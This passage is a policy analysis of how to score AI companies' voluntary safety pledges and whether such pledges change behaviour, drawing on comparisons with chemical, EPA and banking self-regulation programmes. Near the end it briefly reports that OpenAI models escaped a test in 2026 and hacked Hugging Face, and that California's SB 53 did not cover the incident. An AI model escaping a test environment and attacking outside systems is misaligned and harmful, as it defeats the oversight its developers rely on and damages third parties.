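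The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) assessed a different set of promises. In February 2024, 27 companies, including all three cloud providers, signed an accord on deceptive AI content in elections. The Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University, looked at what the companies reported in reply to a US senator, on the accord's website, and in reply to the center's own questions.

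The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) rated each of the accord's eight commitments as met, partly met or not met, or as "not applicable" where a commitment was irrelevant to a company's products. It accepted companies' statements as true and rated a commitment "not met" if the company said nothing about it. Companies that submitted no report at all accounted for 65.5% of the "not met" ratings.

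A company's final rating for each commitment was its best from the three rounds of answers, so answering again could not lower it. Google's short website update on public education earned "partly met", but its letter to the senator named specific projects and earned "met". Google and Microsoft answered all three times, while Amazon skipped the website update. In the Brennan Center's scoring sheets (2025), Amazon met five commitments, partly met one and failed to meet two.

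One of Amazon's failures in the Brennan Center's assessment was on transparency to the public, although Wang and colleagues had given it six of the seven points for public reporting. The two promises overlap, because the accord suggested publishing model cards as one way to be transparent. Amazon had published such documents but apparently didn't mention them in its reply on transparency. Wang and colleagues searched for them, whereas the Brennan Center considered only the companies' replies and the pages they linked to.

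Companies can also be generous in deciding which of their actions count towards a promise. In the set of emails to the Brennan Center that included Schrantz's, Google listed its contribution to NAIRR under the White House commitment to share information on risks. Wang and colleagues had refused Nvidia a point for this kind of contribution because they found no sign that the company had given the government non-public information about risks.

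The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the most recent of these scorecards. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. The index covers nine companies, using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven experts read the evidence and graded each company in six areas, choosing their own weights. Google DeepMind got a C overall (2.01 out of 4.3). Its best grade was a B- for sharing information, and its worst was a D for its plans to prevent AI from causing an existential catastrophe. The index didn't grade Microsoft or Amazon.

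| | Wang and colleagues | Brennan Center | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it scores | The White House commitments | The elections accord | Safety practices in general |
| Evidence | Anything the company published by the end of 2024 | The company's replies to three requests | Public evidence and a company survey, to June 2026 |
| How it treats silence | Zero | "Not met" | Up to each reviewer |
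| Microsoft | 73% | Answered all three requests | Not graded |
| Google | 77% | Answered all three requests | C |
| Amazon | 67% | Five met, one partly met, two not met | Not graded |

Google's 77% and its C measure different things, so they don't contradict each other, and averaging them would be meaningless. Wang and colleagues checked whether Google had done at least the minimum it promised in 2023, while the index's reviewers judged whether the company's practices were good enough for much more powerful models in 2026.

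Outside assessments of the Seoul commitments are less thorough. In the index, they are only one of ten indicators on information sharing. METR's comparison of safety frameworks describes the policies of all three cloud providers, but not whether the companies follow them. The hardest part to score is whether the companies would hold back a model that crossed a threshold.

The index's reviewers also concluded that four companies, including Google DeepMind, had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) treats this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have replaced it. A company that loosens a pledge and then follows the new version would get full marks from anyone who read only the current text, so a scorer should keep a dated copy of the original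 and score changes to the pledge as well as the company's conduct.

### Scoring Microsoft's commitments 11 to 14

Wang and colleagues scored only the commitments that companies made jointly to the White House, so they left out Microsoft's own promises on academic access, NAIRR, annual reporting and a national registry. The table below applies a similar method to those promises, using the four verdicts. The lenient column shows the verdict when any reasonable reading in Microsoft's favour is allowed, and the strict column shows the verdict under the most demanding reading.

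| Commitment | Indicator | Main evidence | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11. Academic access | Can outside academics use models on Azure through a Microsoft programme? | Accelerating Foundation Models Research gives them credits | Met | Met |
| 11. Academic access | Has Microsoft spent more on these programmes since July 2023? | No yearly spending figures | Not shown | Not shown |
| 12. NAIRR | Did Microsoft work with the National Science Foundation on joining the pilot? | It joined and pledged $20 million in credits | Met | Met |
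| 12. NAIRR | Did its contribution help independent research on AI safety? | Credits open to most subjects, with no count of safety projects | Not shown | Not shown |
| 13. Annual report | Has it published a report every year? | Reports in May 2024, June 2025 and September 2026 | Met | Not met |
| 13. Annual report | Do the reports explain its governance and include case studies? | Both, for example the case studies on Phi and MAI-Image-1 | Met | Met |
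| 13. Annual report | Do they cover performance? | Some test results and incident figures, but no count of refused releases | Met | Not met |
| 14. Registry | Has Microsoft supported the creation of a national registry? | Brad Smith's testimony in September 2023 | Met | Not shown |
| 14. Registry | Has it helped with the template and shared it with customers? | No federal project to write one | Not triggered | Not triggered |

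The evidence supports only half of commitment 11. Microsoft wrote in 2023 that the promise built on Accelerating Foundation Models Research, so the programme already existed and its survival doesn't show that investment increased. The NAIRR credits are new investment, but counting them here as well as under commitment 12 would reward Microsoft twice for one donation. Microsoft also wrote that it "would welcome the opportunity to commit" to helping academics develop good practice for frontier research. This is an offer to make a promise later, so it doesn't get an indicator.

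The second indicator for commitment 12 comes from Microsoft's description of the pilot as a way of "facilitating independent academic research relating to the safety of AI systems". NAIRR's public list of projects could settle whether the pilot has supported such research.

The verdict on commitment 13 depends on what "annual" and "performance" mean. For a company report, "annual" more naturally means once per calendar year than once every twelve months, so "met" seems fair. On performance, Microsoft has published only scattered results, so "partly met" would be the most accurate verdict if the scale allowed it.

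### What counts as "support"

The verdict on commitment 14 depends on the standard that the scorer chooses for "support", as the table shows.

| Standard | What Microsoft would have to show | What the public record shows | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opposition | That it hasn't worked against a registry | No known opposition, but lobbying reports don't state which side a company took | Not shown |
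| One endorsement | A public statement in favour after July 2023 | Smith praised a Senate framework that included a public database | Met |
| Sustained advocacy | Repeated calls for a registry, or a detailed proposal | No apparent campaign after 2023 | Not shown |
| Practical help | A draft template, or a public list of its own high-risk systems | Neither appears to exist | Not met |

Microsoft could fairly object that the last standard goes beyond what it promised. The second standard is too easy to meet, because the database was only a small part of the plan Smith praised.

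Sustained advocacy seems the fairest test, because Microsoft's 2023 announcement described the pledge as "advocating for the establishment" of a registry. One appearance before a Senate subcommittee is weak evidence of sustained advocacy, but Microsoft may have done more in private, so the right score is "not shown".

A scorer should choose the standard before looking at the evidence, since it is easy to pick one that gives the expected answer.

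### Adding up the verdicts

Eight indicators remain after excluding the one that was never triggered. Microsoft met six of them (75%) on the lenient standard and three (38%) on the strict one. If the scorer also excludes indicators marked "not shown", the lenient score rises to six out of six (100%). The same evidence can therefore produce scores from 38% to 100%, depending on the scoring rules.

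With so few indicators, it is better to publish the separate verdicts than a percentage. A fair summary is that Microsoft kept its promises to join the NAIRR pilot and to report every year, gave academics access to computing without showing that it had increased its spending, and did little that outsiders can see to support a registry.

Google and Amazon can't get a score on this scale, because they made no equivalent promises on the registry or research computing. Giving them zeros would be wrong, and so would treating them as more reliable because they broke no promises. Any compliance score favours companies that promise little. Putting a table of what each company promised next to the scores makes this bias easier to see.

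Before publishing, a scorer should send the draft to the company and ask for missing evidence. Microsoft could probably settle two of the "not shown" verdicts in an afternoon by providing its yearly spending on academic access since 2022 and a list of the safety projects that used its NAIRR credits. If it declined, the scorer should leave the verdicts unchanged and note the request.

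## How to tell whether a pledge changed behaviour

Whether a company kept a pledge does not show how much the pledge changed its behaviour. Suppose one company promises to keep red-teaming its models and does so, as it would have done anyway. Another promises to red-team every model but only raises the share it tests from 20% to 80%. Someone scoring whether pledges were kept would pass the first company and fail the second, although the second company's pledge probably did more good.

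Wang and colleagues' scores for the White House commitments measure whether companies did what they promised. Finding out whether a pledge changed a company's behaviour requires estimating what the company would have done without it. Wang and colleagues wanted companies to report whether they had acted differently because of the pledge. But companies like to credit their own pledges, so outsiders need comparisons that don't depend on companies' own accounts.

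### Why signers differ from non-signers

Companies often promise what they already do or were about to do, because such promises are easy to keep. Microsoft's programme for giving academics access to models, for example, existed before the company's 2023 promise about it. Researchers call this the selection problem. Companies that sign a pledge differed from the others before signing, so the pledge may not have caused later differences between the two groups.

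Wang and colleagues' results show how hard it is to isolate a pledge's effect. Their six highest-scoring companies were the six signatories that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, and companies that signed early tended to score higher. The forum may have helped its members improve, but they are also the largest frontier developers, with the most staff to write safety documents, and membership itself counted towards the score.

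Selection can also make a pledge look less effective than it is. If the companies with the worst records sign because they most need the good publicity, signers may look worse than non-signers even if the pledge helps.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Twenty companies release AI models, and at the start of 2024 ten of them pledge to publish a safety report with every new model. The pledge has no effect. The table shows the share of new models that came with a report.

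| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten signers | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Ten non-signers | 20% | 30% | 40% |

Signers were 40 percentage points ahead of non-signers in 2024, but they were already 30 points ahead in 2023, before the pledge. A researcher who looks only at 2024 could wrongly attribute the whole gap to the pledge.

Comparing the signers with their own past gives a gain of 20 points. But the non-signers gained 10 points, so something other than the pledge, such as customer demand, was pushing everyone to publish more.

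A better method, called difference-in-differences, is to subtract the non-signers' gain from the signers' gain, which leaves 10 points. This gives the right answer only if the two groups would have improved at the same pace without the pledge, and the 2022 figures show that they wouldn't have. Signers also gained 10 points more than non-signers between 2022 and 2023, before anyone had signed. Subtracting that earlier difference reduces the estimated effect to zero.

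A researcher with no data from before 2023 would have credited the pledge with 10 points. The same method can also make a useful pledge look ineffective. If the pledge had embarrassed non-signers into publishing more, both groups would have improved, and the difference between them would not have reflected the pledge's full effect.

The date a duty becomes law provides another comparison. Companies don't choose the date, and a law usually has a threshold, so a researcher can compare companies just above it with companies just below. A researcher can also compare a topic the law covers with one it doesn't within the same company. The main weakness is that companies know the date in advance, so some will change early.

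### The chemical industry's Responsible Care

The best evidence on industry pledges concerns pollution, because American factories have had to report their toxic emissions since 1987. The US chemical industry's trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care in October 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990 only 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the industry.

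Every member of the association had to adopt the programme's codes, which contained more than 100 management practices but did not specify how much pollution to cut. King and Lenox (2000) pointed out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could satisfy the rule on reducing waste by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress, nobody outside had to check it, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

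King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity, then compared the total with what they would expect from a plant of its size in the same line of business. Larger and better-known firms were more likely to join, and so were firms that polluted more than others in their line of business.

Members then improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, so the safer conclusion is that the programme didn't help its members improve, not that it made them worse. Members may also have looked dirtier than they were because they reported their emissions more carefully.

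The chemical industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have made Responsible Care look like a great success. The industry as a whole improved faster after the programme began, but the programme's members did not. King and Lenox suggest the programme may have drawn attention to the companies outside it. If so, it did some good that would make it look worse in a comparison of members with non-members.

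In a later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that joining Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to roughly four years of lost progress. To deal with selection, they used predictors of whether a firm joined, including whether it had belonged to the trade association before the programme existed. This method assumes that early membership of the association affected pollution only through the programme, which is debatable, but neither study found that joining reduced pollution.

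### The 33/50 programme

Researchers disagree much more about a programme run by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which in 1991 asked companies to help cut national releases of 17 toxic chemicals. EPA's *The 33/50 Program* gives the goals as a cut of 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995, both measured from 1988. About 1,300 companies joined. The agency didn't penalise companies for staying out or dropping out, and those that joined didn't have to set a numerical target.

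The EPA reported that the country had reached the 50% goal in 1994, a year early. However, progress was measured from three years before the programme began, so cuts that companies had already made counted towards the goal. Some of the chemicals also faced new legal limits later in the 1990s, which gave companies another reason to cut early.

Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, show how much the answer depends on which companies are compared. The table shows how far releases of the 17 chemicals fell between 1991 and 1995.

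| Group | Joined | Did not join |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly traded firms in their sample | 42.4% | 43.6% |
| All firms in the EPA's data | 41.8% | 30.4% |
| Plants in their sample, all owned by firms that had joined | 46.3% | 42.8% |
| All plants in the EPA's data owned by firms that had joined | 52.3% | 39.5% |

In the first row the programme appears to have had no effect, while in the second it appears to have cut releases by an extra 11 points. After adjusting for differences between plants, Vidovic and Khanna found no sign that joining had reduced a plant's releases. *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (Bi and Khanna, 2012) also used data on individual plants but found that participants cut their releases significantly faster than non-participants.

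The choice of comparison group probably explains part of the conflict. Vidovic and Khanna mainly compared plants whose parent firms had all joined. This removes many differences between firms, but it would miss the effect of the pledge if head office responded by cutting releases at every plant. A comparison with plants owned by firms that stayed out would capture that effect, but also any other differences between the firms. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) wrote that scholars argue "with equal conviction" that such programmes work and that they don't.

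Innes and Sam (2008) offer a reason why 33/50 might have worked. They found evidence that regulators scrutinised companies less after they joined, that companies joined partly because they expected this, and that pollution fell in return. If they are right, the programme was closer to a bargain with regulators than to a pure pledge.

### Compulsory disclosure

All of these studies rely on the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database that Congress created after the Bhopal disaster. A factory with at least ten full-time employees has to report if it makes or processes 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical in a year, or uses more than 10,000 pounds. The law behind the database requires disclosure but does not limit emissions.

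Publishing the emissions figures seems to have changed some companies' behaviour. Resources' *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation* says that companies featured prominently in an advertisement about polluters immediately approached the EPA and pledged to improve. In 1997 the economists Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found that the firms whose share prices fell most when the figures first came out later cut their emissions more than others in their industries. Some of the reduction may have been ordinary fluctuation, because a plant that has an unusually bad year will usually do better the next.

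It is harder to say how much the inventory reduced pollution overall, because there are no comparable figures from before 1987 and every large factory had to report, which leaves no comparison group. The inventory's clearest benefit is letting outsiders test other programmes. Vidovic and Khanna chose it partly because earlier research had found that companies slanted their voluntary greenhouse gas reports in their own favour.

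AI has no equivalent database, so nobody can repeat King and Lenox's study for it until every large developer has to publish the same outcome measure.

### Banks' climate pledges

More than 138 banks, with over 40% of the world's banking assets, promised through the Net Zero Banking Alliance to bring their lending into line with net-zero emissions by 2050. Each had 18 months to set targets for particular industries. Deutsche Bank, for example, chose oil and gas, power generation, transport and steel.

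*Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) tested banks' climate pledges using the euro area's official records of loans to companies. It compared changes in lending to the targeted industries after a pledge with changes in lending to other industries and in lending by banks that hadn't made one. Pledging banks did not cut lending to the targeted industries any more than other banks did, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out an effect larger than 2.6%. They also did not increase their financing of renewable power any more than other banks did.

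Banks often say they can do more good by pressing polluting customers to improve than by dropping them. Sastry and colleagues tested this too, and found that companies that borrowed from pledging banks were no more likely to set climate targets or reduce their emissions. The banks did benefit, because their ratings for environmental and social responsibility rose substantially after they joined the pledge.

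An earlier version of the paper shows why the comparison group matters. Sastry and colleagues reported that pledging banks had reduced credit to the industries they targeted, but that banks without a pledge had made similar cuts. A pledging bank could truthfully cite its reduction in its annual report even if the pledge had not caused it.

The main limit of this evidence is its timing. The alliance began in 2021 and many of its targets were for 2030, so some banks may have planned to act later. The alliance closed in October 2025, after the largest American banks had left.

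### When a pledge went with an effect

The programmes differed in what happened to a company that did nothing.

| Programme | What backed the promise | Who could check | Evidence of an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Pressure from other members | Outsiders, using compulsory emissions data | No benefit for members, and possibly harm |
| 33/50 | Publicity, and probably lighter scrutiny from regulators | Outsiders, using the same data | Disputed |
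| Net-zero banking | Reputation, and possible removal for failing to report | Mostly the banks themselves | No effect on lending or borrowers' emissions |
| Nuclear power operators' institute | A regulator that could shut a plant | The institute and the regulator | A detailed case study judged it highly successful |

The nuclear case is the most encouraging. American power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. King and Lenox describe how the institute twice passed its assessments to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. The industry also had few companies and little price competition. This evidence is weaker than the statistical studies because it is one scholar's account of one industry, but it is consistent with them.

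Andrew King argues in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, along with impartial checks on compliance. Responsible Care later moved in this direction by making independent third-party certification compulsory in 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*.

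By these standards, the 2023 White House commitments, which had no penalties or outside checks, had little backing.

### What began after the AI pledges

The safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul in May 2024 are the clearest case of an AI pledge changing what companies did. The deadline was the Paris summit in February 2025, and Microsoft, Amazon and Meta all published their first frameworks that month. If each had acted for its own reasons, the dates would probably have been further apart. The pledge didn't cause Anthropic and OpenAI to write their frameworks, which they had published in 2023. The EU was also drafting rules that would call for similar documents, so Microsoft, Amazon and Meta might have written frameworks later in 2025 anyway, but the Seoul pledge probably brought them forward by at least several months.

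Microsoft's annual report also looks like a result of its pledge, though this is less certain. The company had published nothing quite like it before promising one. But Google began its yearly reports well before any such promise, so a large company may publish them for other reasons.

The pledge on research computing probably made less difference. Amazon and Google, the closest comparison available, joined the NAIRR pilot without having promised anything, so Microsoft would probably have joined without its pledge. It might have given less than $20 million, but there is no way to tell.

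Outside measurement may have changed disclosure more directly than the pledges did. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that when its researchers began asking companies for information in 2024, the companies disclosed more and set up internal processes to provide it. The cause is easier to identify here than for a general promise to be transparent, because the companies were responding to a specific request and the researchers were going to publish a score.

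### Promises that companies kept late or withdrew

Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after releasing the model in March 2025. The company told TechCrunch that the first release was "experimental" and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. This was a weak excuse, because Gemini 2.0 Flash was already generally available and had no card.

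Google researchers helped invent model cards in 2019, well before the White House pledge. The delay in publishing a model card suggests that the pledge was too weak to keep Google following even an established practice when it was in a hurry to release a model.

OpenAI may have been in a similar hurry in 2024. Transformer, citing the Washington Post, reported that the company had squeezed its internal testing of GPT-4o into one week, and that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful.

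Anthropic's case is different because it openly withdrew its promise. Its 2023 policy committed it to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that such a commitment made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic also argued that if careful developers stopped, less careful ones would set the pace, which could make the world less safe.

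The original policy seems to have influenced Anthropic. In May 2025 the company added stronger security and filters against help with biological weapons before releasing Claude Opus 4, because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached a threshold in the policy. It also had commercial and legal reasons to do so. The withdrawal is some evidence that the promise to pause constrained Anthropic, since a company gains little by dropping a promise that doesn't affect what it does. But if Kaplan's explanation is right, the promise was least reliable in the situation it was written for, when pausing would be expensive.

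Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, examined how well companies explain changes to their safety frameworks. In Anthropic's February 2026 revision, he counted 86 changes to the company's commitments. Anthropic explained at length why it had loosened its unilateral commitments, but its announcement did not clearly identify 58 of the changes. It never mentioned, for example, that the company had removed a promise to keep a list of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

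In a smaller example, Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision removed the number and dates from a threshold it had defined as a substantial acceleration of AI progress, "e.g. 2x" the rate of 2020 to 2024. The company's announcement nevertheless described the capability levels as "sharpened". Across 12 revisions by seven companies, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them.

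### Before and after SB 53

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to justify material changes to their frameworks, which makes it possible to compare voluntary and compulsory disclosure. Zhu's study appears to contain the only before-and-after comparison so far. The table shows the share of changes that a company's own announcement did not clearly identify.

| | Revision before 1 January 2026 | Revision after |
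|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 56% of 79 changes | 67% of 86 |
| Google DeepMind | 75% of 32 | 48% of 27 |
| OpenAI | 57% of 42 | None |
| Meta | None | 67% of 81 |
| Microsoft | None | 86% of 21 |
| Naver | None | 71% of 24 |
| **All** | **60% of 153** | **67% of 239** |

The seven-point rise in the overall share is very weak evidence of the law's effect, because the two totals mostly cover different companies. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both columns, and they moved in opposite directions. Zhu makes no causal claim. He also relied heavily on AI models to classify the changes, and no one else checked the classification independently.

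The measure also does not show whether companies obeyed the law, because a company can justify a revision without listing each change. Zhu recommends requiring companies to list the changes. The simplest way would be to publish a marked-up copy of the old text, as Anthropic has done for most of its revisions, but not for the largest.

A better study would compare disclosures that SB 53 covers with disclosures it doesn't. A researcher could count the test results that each large developer published in 2024, 2025 and 2026 on catastrophic risks, which the law covers, and on bias, which it doesn't, and do the same for developers below the law's threshold. If disclosure rose only for catastrophic risks, and only at the companies the law covers, SB 53 would be the most likely cause. The study would still include only a handful of companies.

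Enforcement has barely started. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports an allegation by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) concerns a separate incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. In November the state's attorney general sued OpenAI over allegedly deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). If the state wins, companies will have more reason to keep their safety promises and to make fewer of them.

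### Whether pledges lead to law or delay it

Some people see pledges as early versions of laws. Shannon Kellogg, an Amazon vice-president, said in 2024 that the White House commitments had "served as a foundation" for the company's work with policymakers, and several people told Transformer that pledges let governments see prototypes of possible policies. Safety frameworks are good evidence for this view. Anthropic published one voluntarily in 2023, 16 companies promised them in Seoul in 2024, and California made them compulsory for large developers in 2025.

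But legislators have copied only some pledges. California's SB 53 requires companies to publish information that the leading ones already largely published, while Microsoft's registry of high-risk systems made no progress in Congress. SB 53 is also less strict than SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024 (Mondaq, *California Enacts SB 53, Setting New Standards for Frontier AI Safety Disclosures*). Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that legislators weakened SB 53 after the technology industry lobbied them. A pledge can therefore become the upper limit of what a law requires as well as its starting point.

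In 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the incident, and that the law's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, called this a mistake.

Other people think companies make pledges to avoid regulation. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes this as a common motive, and the chemical industry gave it as one of its reasons for Responsible Care. The best AI example is a letter OpenAI sent to Governor Newsom in August 2025, while SB 53 was before the California legislature. The company asked the state to treat developers as complying with its rules if they had signed the EU's voluntary code or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

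There is less evidence that pledges have held off legislation. President Biden signed his executive order on AI three months after the first White House commitments, and the EU, California and New York have all passed laws since. Congress hasn't, but it has also failed for years to pass a general privacy law, so the AI pledges may not be the reason. The Hugging Face incident seems to have changed OpenAI's position more than any pledge did. Afterwards, the company asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

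Pledges could also help rivals to coordinate. A company may be willing to delay a model for safety tests if it knows that its competitors will do the same. Anthropic reasoned this way when it dropped its commitment to pause, objecting to acting alone. The evidence suggests that pledges can coordinate easy, visible actions, such as publishing a framework by a certain date, but they have done badly when companies had to give up more. Several AI companies have weakened their promises to pause, and the big American banks left their alliance once membership brought political and legal trouble.

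King and Lenox note that antitrust law often limits how far companies can punish each other for breaking a joint agreement. A government can impose the penalty itself, as the nuclear regulator did. Chris Painter of METR similarly said in 2024 that AI testing would eventually need "external assessments with teeth".

The remaining criticism is that safety commitments protect large companies from smaller competitors. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, argued in 2023 that some big technology companies were encouraging fear of AI because they did not want to compete with open-source models. This is a reasonable worry about the licensing regime that Microsoft supported, since a licence requirement can keep a company out of the market. It applies much less to the pledges, because a small company can decline to sign, or sign and do little. Inflection, for example, signed in July 2023, scored 37%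 in Wang and colleagues' study, and faced no penalty for it.

SB 53 mostly avoids the problem too, because its main duties apply only to large developers. The greater risk for small companies is probably that large customers will demand the same documents from every supplier, whatever its size.
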